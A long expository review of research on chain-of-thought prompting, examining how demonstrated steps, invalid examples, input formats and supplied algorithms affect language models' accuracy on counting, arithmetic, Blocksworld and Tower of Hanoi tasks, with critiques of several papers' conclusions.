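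The average of 14 points therefore applies only to these tasks at the lengths tested. The conference paper's abstract mentions "over a 50% improvement" from the best prompts. The largest gain over a generic chain of thought in the GPT-4o mini results was 42 points, on odds-first with ten letters.

### Failure modes

Zhang and colleagues describe four ways a chain of thought can go wrong. When the model picks its own steps, it can choose a poor method or write what they call "fake" reasoning, which looks like worked steps but contains no useful intermediate results. The other two, redundant generation and recursive reasoning (both introduced earlier), occur when a person prescribes the steps.

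The scores suggest that repeated copying does more harm than recounting. The palindrome template with repeated copying scored 71.3%, about 20 points below the prompt without steps. The template that recounts all the digits at every position scored 90.1%, slightly above the prompt without steps. However, the counting task may be a weak test. If its lists were random arrangements of ten zeros and ten ones, ones would outnumber zeros at some point in ten lists out of eleven, and a model that always gave the more common answer would score 91%.

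The published transcripts illustrate the failure modes but also suggest other explanations. In the transcript for "fake" reasoning, the model correctly reverses a list of fifteen letters in one step, then loses two letters while joining the list into the single string the prompt requires. The transcript for the bad reversal template ends with a similar slip. The good template has the model build the string letter by letter, so some of its advantage may come from never having to join a list.

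The paper presents one even-pairs transcript as a success for good steps and another as a failure for bad steps, but the model departs from the given steps in both. The good prompt asks for the current count after every letter. The model instead writes only "increment" or "no increment" each time and adds up at the end, which is essentially the bad template, and its answer is right. Under the bad prompt, the model adds an unrequested running number after each "True", as the good template asks, and its answer is wrong.

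The two transcripts show that the scores measure the effect of giving an instruction, which can differ from the effect of following it, though two examples can't establish anything about the averages. The list reversal results show the same difference on a larger scale. A model that followed the bad template exactly would return the original list and almost never be right. GPT-4o mini still gave the correct answer 30.9% of the time at length 10, so it must have departed from the steps in nearly all of those cases.

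### Differences other than the steps

Each condition had only one wording, so any other difference between two prompts is counted as an effect of the steps. This could be a serious problem on the odds-first task, where the model has to list the letters in odd positions and then those in even positions. Every prompt gives the same example, in which a, b, c, d becomes "bdac", which is correct only if positions are counted from 0, as in most programming languages. The good prompt uses the phrase odd "index", a programming term that suggests counting from 0, while the bad prompt uses odd "position", which most people would count from 1, giving "acbd".

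A model that followed the bad steps perfectly but counted from 1 would get a different answer from the one in the example. This may explain why bad steps scored only 2.0% when the prompt without steps scored 22.9%. Zhang and Ding had counted from 1 in their version of the task, so the convention changed between the papers. Zhang and colleagues say they have released all the model's responses, so searching those for answers that count from 1 would show whether this happened. Odds-first also shows the largest gains from good steps, and without it the average gain over the generic prompt falls from 14.4 to 12.2 points.

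The good prompt for the ring has a milder problem. It tells the model to raise or lower a variable called "state" after each move, without telling it to write down the value. The model may well have done so anyway, but Zhang and colleagues advise users to specify the text to produce at each step, and this prompt does not.

### Steps compared with input format

The way a prompt presents the letters can matter as much as the steps. Zhang and colleagues wrote most of their inputs as lists with quotation marks and commas to keep each letter in its own token. They report that, in a side test with 5 to 10 items, this format raised sorting accuracy under a generic chain of thought by about 30 points, from 24.4% to 54.2%. Giving the model good steps but keeping the plain string raised accuracy by less than 4 points, to 28.0%.

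The 30-point difference is probably a mistake. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of test in more detail, and there the list format raises letter-sorting accuracy only from 24.6% to 32.0%. The side test's list scores, 54.2% with a generic prompt and 64.7% with good steps, closely match that paper's scores for digits in plain strings, 56.2% and 64.7%. Its scores for reversing lists, 39.1% and 51.1%, are identical to that paper's scores for dictionary words in plain strings. The side test was meant to compare strings with lists, but it seems to have compared letters with digits and words.

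The more detailed paper still supports the general point. The table shows its results for GPT-4o mini reversing random letters.

| Letters | Generic, string | Generic, list | Good steps, string | Good steps, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 46.0 | 70.0 | 50.2 | 72.1 |
| 10–15 | 8.6 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 56.9 |
| 15–20 | 2.5 | 20.1 | 24.9 | 44.4 |
| 20–25 | 0.3 | 9.6 | 18.6 | 31.3 |
| 25–30 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 |

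With the shortest inputs, the list format adds 24 points to the generic score and good steps add 4. With 15 to 20 letters, the format adds about 18 points, good steps add 22, and the two together add 42. An evaluator who changed both at once could not tell how much each contributed.

Good steps may also need the right input format to work. In the 2024 counting study, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini count the a's in sequences of 30 to 40 letters. With spaces between the letters, good steps raised accuracy from 8.4% under the generic prompt to 10.9%. With commas and spaces, they raised it from 24.0% to 28.1%, and when quotation marks were added, from 34.9% to 56.1%. On a plain string, accuracy with good steps was 2.0%, below the 6.4% for answering immediately, probably because a template that updates a count after every letter is hard to follow when the model doesn't receive the letters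 separately.

Accuracy also depended on which letter the model counted. With good steps and the clearest format, it counted b's correctly 70.8% of the time and a's 56.1%. That gap of nearly 15 points is as large as the average gain from good steps in the nine-task study. The researchers suspect that rarer letters carry less distracting information from training, and they found a similar gap between z and e. Accuracy varied by less than 1% on average when they repeated a test, so the results are stable for a given prompt, but repeating a test doesn't measure how much they would change with a different wording.

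### Tests on other models

The two tokenization papers also report the counting test on other models, but without comparing good and bad steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen Turbo received only the good steps. In strings of 30 to 40 letters, Claude counted the a's correctly 50.6% of the time when the strings were plain and 91.4% when commas and spaces separated the letters. Qwen Turbo's accuracy rose from 16.2% with plain strings to 68.1% with quotation marks and commas. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, received plain strings and the question alone, and scored 50%. The much smaller GPT-4o mini, which Zhang and colleagues use as a contrast, scored roughly 70% with separated letters and good steps. They attribute o1's lower score to tokenization, but they don't report testing o1 with separated letters.

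No one seems to have published a repeat of the four-condition design on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Zhang and colleagues expect their findings to hold for other language models because developers build and train them in similar ways, but that is a conjecture. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both date from 2024 and are far behind current models. A repeat would probably need much longer lists, since a current model might score close to 100% on lists of 20 items whatever steps were in the prompt.

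## Does a model follow a demonstrated algorithm or only imitate its form?

A language model sometimes follows a demonstrated algorithm closely enough to reproduce its errors. At other times it copies little but the layout and solves the problem by a method it learned in training. Errors in the scaffold lead to wrong answers if the model follows the steps, but they can go unnoticed if it copies only the layout. In that case, a good score is no evidence that the model learned a procedure from the prompt. Written instructions raise the same question. Given a rule that leaves a list unchanged, GPT-4o mini still reversed nearly a third of short lists correctly. Most of the evidence on demonstrations dates from 2022 to 2024 and comes from models that are now far out of date.

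### Teaching addition in the prompt

The best evidence that a model can learn an algorithm from examples comes from algorithmic prompting, in which Zhou and colleagues explain every operation of a worked example. If an example contains a carry but doesn't explain it, as in the earlier sum 182 + 376, more than one rule fits. More examples would eliminate some of these rules, but the model would still have to guess the right one.

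Their prompt instead shows how to calculate the carry. For 128 + 367, the last digits and the incoming carry add up to 8 + 7 + 0 = 15. Dividing 15 by 10 leaves a remainder of 5, which becomes the last digit of the answer, and the next carry is (15 − 5)/10 = 1. A model that repeats these lines with new digits calculates the carry each time.

Zhou and colleagues gave Codex three such examples, with answers of up to five digits, and tested it on sums with answers of up to 19 digits. It got 90.5% of the 19-digit sums right, compared with 9.5% when the examples showed only questions and answers. On parity, two examples with lists of up to eight digits gave 95.0% accuracy on lists of twenty, while the best earlier prompt scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. Accuracy was still around 80% for lists of thirty. Accuracy rose from 16.7% to 65.6% on subtraction and from 5.5% to 79.7% on multiplication,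 each at the greatest length that fitted in the model's context. The jump in length matters because familiarity with short sums would not be enough to get a 19-digit sum right.

Accuracy fell considerably when Zhou and colleagues removed the line that derives the carry. A bare scratchpad, which shows the partial results and carries without deriving them, performed extremely badly as a prompt. They suspect that its rigid layout steered Codex away from memorized answers but didn't make the rule clear enough to use instead.

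The researchers also put errors into the demonstrations. For example, the corrupted demonstration of 128 + 367 adds 8 and 6 instead of 8 and 7 but still gives 15, so the final answer of 495 remains correct. Accuracy fell only slightly when a minority of the steps contained such an error, but it fell to nearly zero when every step did.

This result is hard to explain if Codex only copied the layout and added the numbers in its own way. But it doesn't quite show that Codex followed the demonstrated procedure. A model that reproduced the corrupted pattern exactly would lower each digit of the second number by one, write the sum of the original digits, and still get the right answer. Codex may instead have lowered the digits as in the prompt and then added those correctly, which would turn 128 + 367 into 128 + 256 = 384. It would then have taken the steps from the prompt and used arithmetic learned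 in training. Counting how many of the wrong answers fit this pattern would test this explanation.

Another test gives more evidence of this mixture. The prompt uses the labels "Len" for the length of a number and "Max" for the larger of two lengths. In a version stripped of most ordinary language, replacing these labels with meaningless strings lowered Codex's accuracy, and replacing them with "Str" and "Min", which mean something else in programming, lowered it a lot. The examples used the new labels consistently, so the change should not have affected the accuracy of a model that learned only from the examples. Codex evidently relied on what the words meant in its training data.

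### Addition inside word problems

An algorithm that works on its own can interfere with the rest of a larger task. Zhou and colleagues took 108 GSM8K problems that need only addition and wrote the addition algorithm into two of the eight worked examples. A marker in the prompt indicated whether Codex should use the algorithm on the new problem. Codex became much worse at working out which numbers to add when the marker was on, but its accuracy hardly changed when the marker was off, even though the algorithm was still in the prompt. Asking for a short plan first recovered some of the loss.

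They then gave the two jobs to separate copies of the model. One worked out the solution and passed each addition problem to the other, which had only the addition prompt. The test used about fifty GSM8K problems with larger numbers.

| | Overall | Solution set up correctly | Additions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary chain of thought | 27.4% | 70.6% | 61.9% |
| Second model does the additions | 55.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |

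Overall accuracy doubled because the additions became almost perfect. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop in correct set-ups to interference from the special markers that call the second model, but the drop is about six problems and could be chance. The loss in the first experiment is better evidence of interference. It means that a correct algorithm can lower a score if it dominates the prompt for a task whose main difficulty is something else.

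### Invalid steps with nearly the same scores

During the same months, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that the content of a demonstration could be wrong with little effect. They rewrote eight standard GSM8K examples so that the steps no longer supported the answer. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The original steps add 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtract 35 to get 39. The rewritten steps subtract 32 from 42 to get 10, add 35 to get 45, then subtract an unexplained 6 to get 39.

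In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) made smaller changes, such as writing 5 + 3 = 7, and tested them on a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model. The table gives both studies' results in percent.

| Study | Model | Task | No steps | Valid steps | Invalid steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | PaLM | GSM8K | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 |
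| Wang and colleagues | text-davinci-003 | GSM8K | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Flan-PaLM | GSM8K | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 |
| Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh | PaLM-62B | GSM8K | 10.1 | 27.4 | 24.4 |
| Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh | PaLM-62B | Dates | 31.6 | 45.2 | 44.8 |
| Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh | PaLM-62B | Sorting | 46.0 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh | PaLM-62B | Sports | 71.1 | 93.7 | 46.0 |

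With invalid steps in the prompt, text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, keeps 73% of the improvement that valid steps produce. This is a better measure than the usual summary, that invalid steps keep over 80% of the accuracy, because the model scores 15.4% with no steps. The difference between the two prompts is also too large to be chance. The model solved 196 of the 800 problems with only one of the prompts, 134 with the valid one and 62 with the invalid one. These numbers suggest a modest systematic difference, although Wang and colleagues concluded that one was unlikely after finding the same kinds of mistakes under both prompts.

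When text-davinci-002 solved a problem correctly after seeing invalid examples, its output almost always contained valid working. The examples had apparently prompted it to show working, but it had not followed their reasoning or copied their faults. Invalid examples lowered performance less for text-davinci-003, a later version, and not at all for Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on worked solutions to arithmetic problems. Wang and colleagues infer that the more a model has already learned about a task, the less it depends on the demonstration.

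When the working in the examples used different numbers and a different story from the question above it, text-davinci-002 scored 11.0%, less than with no steps. In 15 of the 20 responses that Wang and colleagues checked, the model's own working was also unrelated to the new question, so it copied the irrelevance of these examples although it had not copied the invalid logic of the others. Unlike the examples with invalid logic, these also ended in wrong answers, but that can't fully explain the low score. Changing only the numbers made the answers wrong too, and accuracy was still 27.5%.

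The sorting result in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the "steps" in that task are just the sorted list with less-than signs between the numbers. They contain no procedure that an error could disrupt.

The sports task is the clear exception to the pattern. It asks whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. The worked example states that Murray is a basketball player and that being perfect from the line is part of basketball. The answer is yes if the two sports match. Naming the wrong sport in the examples cut accuracy from 93.7% to 46.0%, well below the score without steps. The model only has to compare the two sports it has just written, so getting one wrong leads directly to a wrong answer.

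Critics objected that these studies used only a few, easy tasks. In response, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, tested Codex on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks chosen because earlier models did worse on them than people. They gave Codex three examples per task. In one invalid example, the reasoning is that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. Averaged over the tasks, Codex did almost as well with invalid examples as with valid ones, and better than with examples that gave only answers, though the ranking of the three varied from task to task.

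Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the published prompts for at least three of the tasks already contained errors. In one, the worked solution replaces −41 with −61 and then multiplies −61 by −3 to get 123, the right answer to the original problem. The researchers who wrote the prompts confirmed the mistakes. Nobody had noticed them from the scores, so a respectable score doesn't show that the demonstrations in the prompt are correct.

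### Stacking blocks

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether a model can apply a demonstrated procedure to problems larger than the examples. They used Blocksworld, a standard planning exercise in which a hand moves one block at a time to turn one arrangement into another. In their simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order, so the model only has to find the bottom block and add the rest in turn. The examples showed stacks of 2 and 3 blocks, and the 261 test problems had stacks of 3 to 20.

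The prompts range from general to narrow. One annotates each action with the arrangement of blocks before and after it and the reason the action is allowed. A second demonstrates a universal algorithm, which puts every block on the table and then builds the required stacks. This algorithm solves any Blocksworld problem in at most twice the minimum number of moves. A third covers only problems where the blocks start on the table.

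| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Stacking examples without working | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Arrangement before and after each action | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Universal algorithm | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Narrow stacking algorithm | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that models match patterns rather than learn general procedures. They also conclude that only the narrowest prompt comes close to the improvement from 3.8% to 59.3%, but their results don't support this. For both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, the universal algorithm achieved about 85% of the narrow prompt's gain. GPT-4 scored 8 points higher with the narrow prompt, but Claude 3 Opus scored nearly 13 points higher with the universal algorithm, a difference unlikely to be due to chance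 with 261 problems.

The prompt that records the arrangement writes down the full state at every step, and its rules are valid, but it gives no way to choose the next action. It therefore shows how to check a plan but not how to find one. All three models did far better with the universal algorithm. This improvement evidently required more than a long, orderly demonstration, so the models must have used something in the content of the algorithm.

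The decline on taller stacks is better evidence for Stechly and colleagues' view. Accuracy fell with every prompt as the stacks grew beyond those in the examples, whereas a conventional planning program solved every problem. A person who understood the procedure would find stacking twenty blocks more tedious than stacking three, but no harder. Even so, the decline can't have been as abrupt as the paper's summary suggests. If the test contained roughly equal numbers of each height, stacks of three to five blocks would make up only a sixth of the problems, so GPT-4 must have solved many with much taller stacks to reach 59.3% accuracy.

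### Coins, letters and sums

The same researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo on tasks from the original chain-of-thought studies. In the coin task, a form of parity, a coin starts heads up, each of several people either flips it or leaves it alone, and the question is whether it is still heads up. Accuracy was 98.89% with correct worked examples, 96.76% with incorrect ones, and 95.71% with only "Let's think step by step" and no examples. Because the model could already do the task without examples, the similar scores for correct and incorrect ones are not strong evidence that the content of a demonstration is irrelevant.

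Joining the last letters of a list of words gave a similar result, with 51.06% for correct examples, 48.15% for incorrect ones and 52.54% for the generic prompt. As the lists grew, GPT-4 Turbo still produced the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues infer that the examples changed the style of the answer without teaching the model a procedure.

They also invented a variant that a model is unlikely to have encountered, in which it has to join letter 1 of word 1, letter 2 of word 2, and so on down the list. On this task, worked examples raised accuracy from 1.81% to 26.00%. Without a score for the generic prompt, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the demonstrated steps and how much from writing out steps at all.

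Stechly and colleagues' argument from arithmetic is less convincing. The task was to simplify expressions such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)), in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Five models, including GPT-4 Turbo, correctly answered all 118 one-digit calculations that can occur, yet GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell steadily as the expressions got longer. They reason that small errors can't have accumulated, so the model must have failed to learn the algorithm.

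That doesn't follow, because at each step the model has to find the next operation and copy the rest of the expression as well as calculate. Zhou and colleagues examined the errors Codex made with their addition prompt and found that it had added every pair of digits correctly. In over half of the problems it got wrong, it had miscopied the unprocessed digits of the second number. A model that makes a copying error in one step out of fifty would finish a 29-step problem correctly only 56% of the time, even if its arithmetic were perfect.

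In another result that supports the same conclusion, telling GPT-4 Turbo that every intermediate result is a single digit raised its accuracy with worked examples from 50.4% to 69.3%. The hint adds nothing to the algorithm, but it lets the model detect some of its errors.

### When do errors in a demonstration matter?

One way to reconcile these findings is that demonstrated errors hurt performance when the model computes its answer from the written steps, but have little effect when it has already learned the procedure and only needs a format. Long addition and the sports task would be examples of the first case, and coin flips with GPT-4 Turbo an example of the second. This would also explain why performance didn't drop for Flan-PaLM, which had the most relevant training.

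Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022) tested this idea well in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning* by trying the same kind of error on tasks of different difficulty and models of different strength. The errors in their examples carry through to the answer. One example wrongly gives the last letters of "Bill Gates" as y and e, so its answer is "ye". The chocolate problem wrongly gives 32 + 42 = 62, so its answer is 62 − 35 = 27. All figures in the table are percentages.

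| Model | Steps in the examples | Letters of two words | Two coin flips | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | None | 10.5 | 68.0 | 11.0 |
| text-davinci-001 | Correct | 85.0 | 100 | 25.0 |
| text-davinci-001 | Incorrect | 67.5 | 52.0 | 10.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | None | 16.0 | 99.0 | 26.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | Correct | 100 | 100 | 57.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | Incorrect | 99.5 | 100 | 16.5 |

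The letter and coin-flip tasks support the part about prior learning. After seeing incorrect steps, the weaker model fell to chance on coin flips, while the stronger one was unaffected. But the letter task shows that a model can depend on its written steps without being harmed by errors in the examples. The answer in that task is just the written letters joined together, and text-davinci-002 scored only 16.0% without the steps. It still wrote the correct letters after seeing examples with wrong ones, presumably because it had already learned what "last letter" means.

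School mathematics doesn't fit so well. The same model lost 9 points on GSM8K in Wang and colleagues' study, but here it lost 41 points and did worse than with no steps. Its knowledge of the procedure can hardly explain the difference, because the model and the type of problem are the same.

A difference in the errors might explain the conflicting results. Wang and colleagues' examples go wrong in a different way each time and still reach the right answer, so they contain no consistent rule that a model could apply to the next problem. Ye and colleagues used examples with a sensible plan and wrong sums, and a model can continue that pattern by getting its own sums wrong. The addition experiment is consistent with this explanation. Scattered errors barely lowered Codex's accuracy, while an error repeated in every step ruined it, even though Codex could add short numbers without help. So an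 error may also have to be regular enough to copy before it does much damage.

This is a conjecture based on experiments that differ in other ways, and at least one result is hard to reconcile with it. PaLM-62B lost only three points on GSM8K when Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put wrong sums in its demonstrations. A proper test would use one model and one set of problems, and vary only how regular the errors are and whether the demonstrated answers are right.

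The effect of incorrect working also depends on the number of examples. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division in GSM8K examples but kept the final answers correct. With four or five examples, the swaps made almost no difference, as in the earlier studies. With forty, the swaps halved accuracy, as did shifting every date in the working by 30 days on a task about dates.

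Results on the coin-flip task were different in that study. Incorrect reasoning steps had little effect however many examples the prompt contained, but reversing the final answers greatly reduced accuracy because the models learned to swap yes and no. Swapping two answers is about the simplest rule a model could copy. The earlier finding that invalid demonstrations are almost harmless may therefore depend on prompts having only a handful of examples, where the model's training outweighs the evidence in the prompt.

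Training on faulty solutions gives a looser parallel. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on solutions with 70% of their digits corrupted scored 62% on average, only 4.3 points below one trained on correct solutions.

A likely reason, according to *Shape of Thought* (2025), is that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains many correct steps that a model can learn from. Random digit errors also have no pattern to copy. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so these results are only weak evidence of how a model uses a few examples in a prompt.

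In more recent cases, newer models still fall back on what they learned in training. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) gave a model a wrong answer and asked for a student's mistaken reasoning that would lead to it. The model often solved the problem correctly and then added an unjustified step to reach the wrong answer, which the paper calls "correct-then-fudge". In one example from *MMCL-Bench* (2026), the prompt gave the rules of a variant of shogi, or Japanese chess, that allows two unpromoted pawns in a column. Claude Opus 4.6, with its thinking mode on, applied the standard rule against this and judged a legal move illegal.

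*From Harm to Help* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which reasoning models copied intermediate steps, and sometimes the conclusion, from a demonstration that only shared some wording with the question. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often either failure happens. But they suggest that an evaluator testing whether a model can follow a demonstrated procedure should choose a procedure that gives a different answer from the familiar method.

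## Why can a model fail when it is given the correct algorithm?

A model given a correct algorithm in its prompt still has to execute every step. On a long task, it can fail because small errors build up or because one step is too hard for it. Either way, the final answer is wrong even if the model understood the algorithm.

The best-known case comes from researchers at Apple. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can grow in size while the rules stay the same:

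- In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks has to move from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127 and ten need 1,023.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
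- Blocks World is the block-stacking exercise described earlier.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had to write out the full list of moves. Each had a limit of 64,000 tokens, and the researchers analysed 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. Accuracy fell to nearly zero once a puzzle passed a certain size, which varied with the model. On the Tower of Hanoi, failures began at around eight disks. Near that size, the models also began to write less before answering, although they were mostly well below the token limit.

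Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Accuracy did not improve, and it collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. This surprised them, because devising a solution should take much more computation than carrying one out. They concluded that the models have a limited ability to follow logical steps.

The result is less surprising if the models already knew the algorithm. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the prompt may have added nothing new. By contrast, GPT-4 could hardly stack blocks until the prompt supplied an algorithm. If a score stays the same with the algorithm in the prompt, the model is probably failing at execution rather than planning. But this experiment can't show what goes wrong during execution.

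### Objections to the puzzle experiment

The most widely read reply is Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing, and Lawsen later described the paper as a joke filled with errors, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Some of its arguments are sound nonetheless.

One argument is that a long list of moves may exceed the model's output limit. At ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for the 4,095 moves that twelve disks need, but not for the 8,191 moves that thirteen need. But failures began at about eight disks, where the 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain the collapse. Lawsen's revised version acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) rule out this problem in advance in *BeyondBench* by estimating about 12 tokens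 per Hanoi move and leaving out any puzzle whose shortest solution would exceed the model's output limit.

The revised version argues instead that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model listed some moves and then wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". A program that checks for a complete solution counts this as a failure even if every listed move is right. Early stopping probably explains some of the failures, but not all. Shojaee and colleagues also recorded where the first error occurred. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ten disks, that error was often around move 100.

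The objection about River Crossing is correct. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs, and with that boat the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so we can learn nothing about the models from their scores of zero on those puzzles. This flaw doesn't affect the result about supplied algorithms, which comes from the other two puzzles. It also doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the three-pair puzzle, which has an 11-move solution.

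Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens and accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate it reliably. This supports the idea that the models already knew the algorithm, but it is weaker evidence that they could have worked it out, because they may have recalled such a common program. The computer that runs the program executes the 32,767 moves, so the model only has to state the procedure. The result is therefore consistent with the other experiment, in which the models only had to carry out the procedure and did badly.

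### Asking for a few moves at a time

A model can fail even when a long answer is split into shorter ones. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (July 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks, and the model failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

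River Crossing results changed greatly when the researchers used only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four people, but did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The large puzzle has an easy method because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings, but the routine never changes, and the model only has to track which pairs are still waiting. A long solution is therefore not necessarily hard to execute. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) likewise treats solution growth as only one of three properties that limit how well a model can learn a puzzle, along with the number of possible actions and how local each move is.

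A second rerun, from October 2025, removed the need for the models to keep track of the disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a program that carried out each move, blocked illegal ones and returned the new position. Accuracy collapsed at a smaller number of disks than when the models wrote the whole solution at once. The models often returned to earlier positions, and with eight disks they repeated an earlier continuation about 40% of the time. Su and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain, but their result suggests that losing track of the disks was not the only problem.

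Neither group reports giving the models an algorithm, so neither rerun tests whether a model can follow one. This matters because the position of the disks partway through the puzzle can be a poor record of the algorithm's state. The usual step-by-step method for the Tower of Hanoi moves the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and makes the only legal move of another disk in between. Choosing the next move is easy if the prompt includes the previous one, but a model given only the position of the disks has to work out whether to move the smallest disk. One way is to go through the disks from largest to smallest and find where each has to go next, with each answer depending on the one before. For eight disks, that takes eight small calculations within a single step. This may partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro failed even when it had to write only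 a few moves. It can't explain the looping in the October experiment, where the models did see their earlier moves.

### How small errors add up

A model that rarely makes a mistake on any single move can still fail almost every long puzzle, as with the copying errors in long arithmetic problems. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting all n moves right is pⁿ. The table shows this chance for several sizes of the Tower of Hanoi.

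| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 7 disks (127) | 8 disks (255) | 10 disks (1,023) | 12 disks (4,095) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 28% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 88% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 100% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 66% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. At 99.9% accuracy per move, success falls from 88% with seven disks to 77%, 60%, 36%, 13% and 2% with eight to twelve disks. On a graph of success against number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though accuracy per move stays the same. The shape of the curve is therefore not evidence that reasoning breaks down at a certain size. These compounding errors also explain how a correct algorithm can fail to help, since it raises the score only if it makes individual moves more accurate.

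Training a model on the procedure can make it more accurate, but this works unevenly. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on Tower of Hanoi solutions with up to eight disks, using a format that let them look up earlier text with a memory tool. The transformers solved eight disks perfectly but were right at most 5% of the time on anything larger. Mamba, a type of model with a fixed-size memory, solved twelve disks 49% of the time, which corresponds to about 99.98% accuracy per move by the formula above. But this was the best of ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and the results varied a lot. The same type of model, trained to add numbers of up to five digits, added 1,000-digit numbers without error. Malach and colleagues point out that the length of the answer grows exponentially in the Tower of Hanoi, unlike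 in their other tasks.

A constant error rate doesn't fit the Apple results very well. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake around move 100 with ten disks, its error rate was very roughly 1% per move. At that rate it would have solved the five-disk puzzle only 73% of the time, but its accuracy there was almost perfect. With twelve disks its first mistake came before move 50, even though the rules and the algorithm were the same. So the error rate per move seems to rise with the size of the puzzle.

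### A law for errors that build on one another

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the formula for independent errors fits their data badly, and they propose a different one. They attribute the errors to imprecise attention, the mechanism by which each layer draws on earlier text. At each step of a long addition, for example, the model needs only two digits and a carry. If its attention is slightly imprecise, it also draws some information from other digits. Because the same imprecise attention operates at every step, these small errors tend to add up instead of cancelling out. Once the total passes a threshold, the model writes a wrong token.

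For a task of length c, they derive the accuracy

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. The parameter r measures the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly replace the right one. Both depend on the model and the prompt. The formula is easier to picture as an arrow with q random components, whose typical length grows in proportion to c. The accuracy is the probability that the arrow stays shorter than the threshold. When q is 2, the formula reduces to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

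The table compares this version with independent errors. The noise r is set so that both give 88% at 127 moves. The values are illustrative, and Raju and Netrapalli did not fit them.

| Moves | 31 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, 99.9% per move | 97% | 88% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| Raju and Netrapalli's formula, q = 2 | 100% | 88% | 41% | 12% | 3% |

With their formula, accuracy stays close to 100% for longer and then falls much faster, dropping to about a quarter each time the length doubles. This is closer to what happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly perfect on a short puzzle and unreliable on longer ones.

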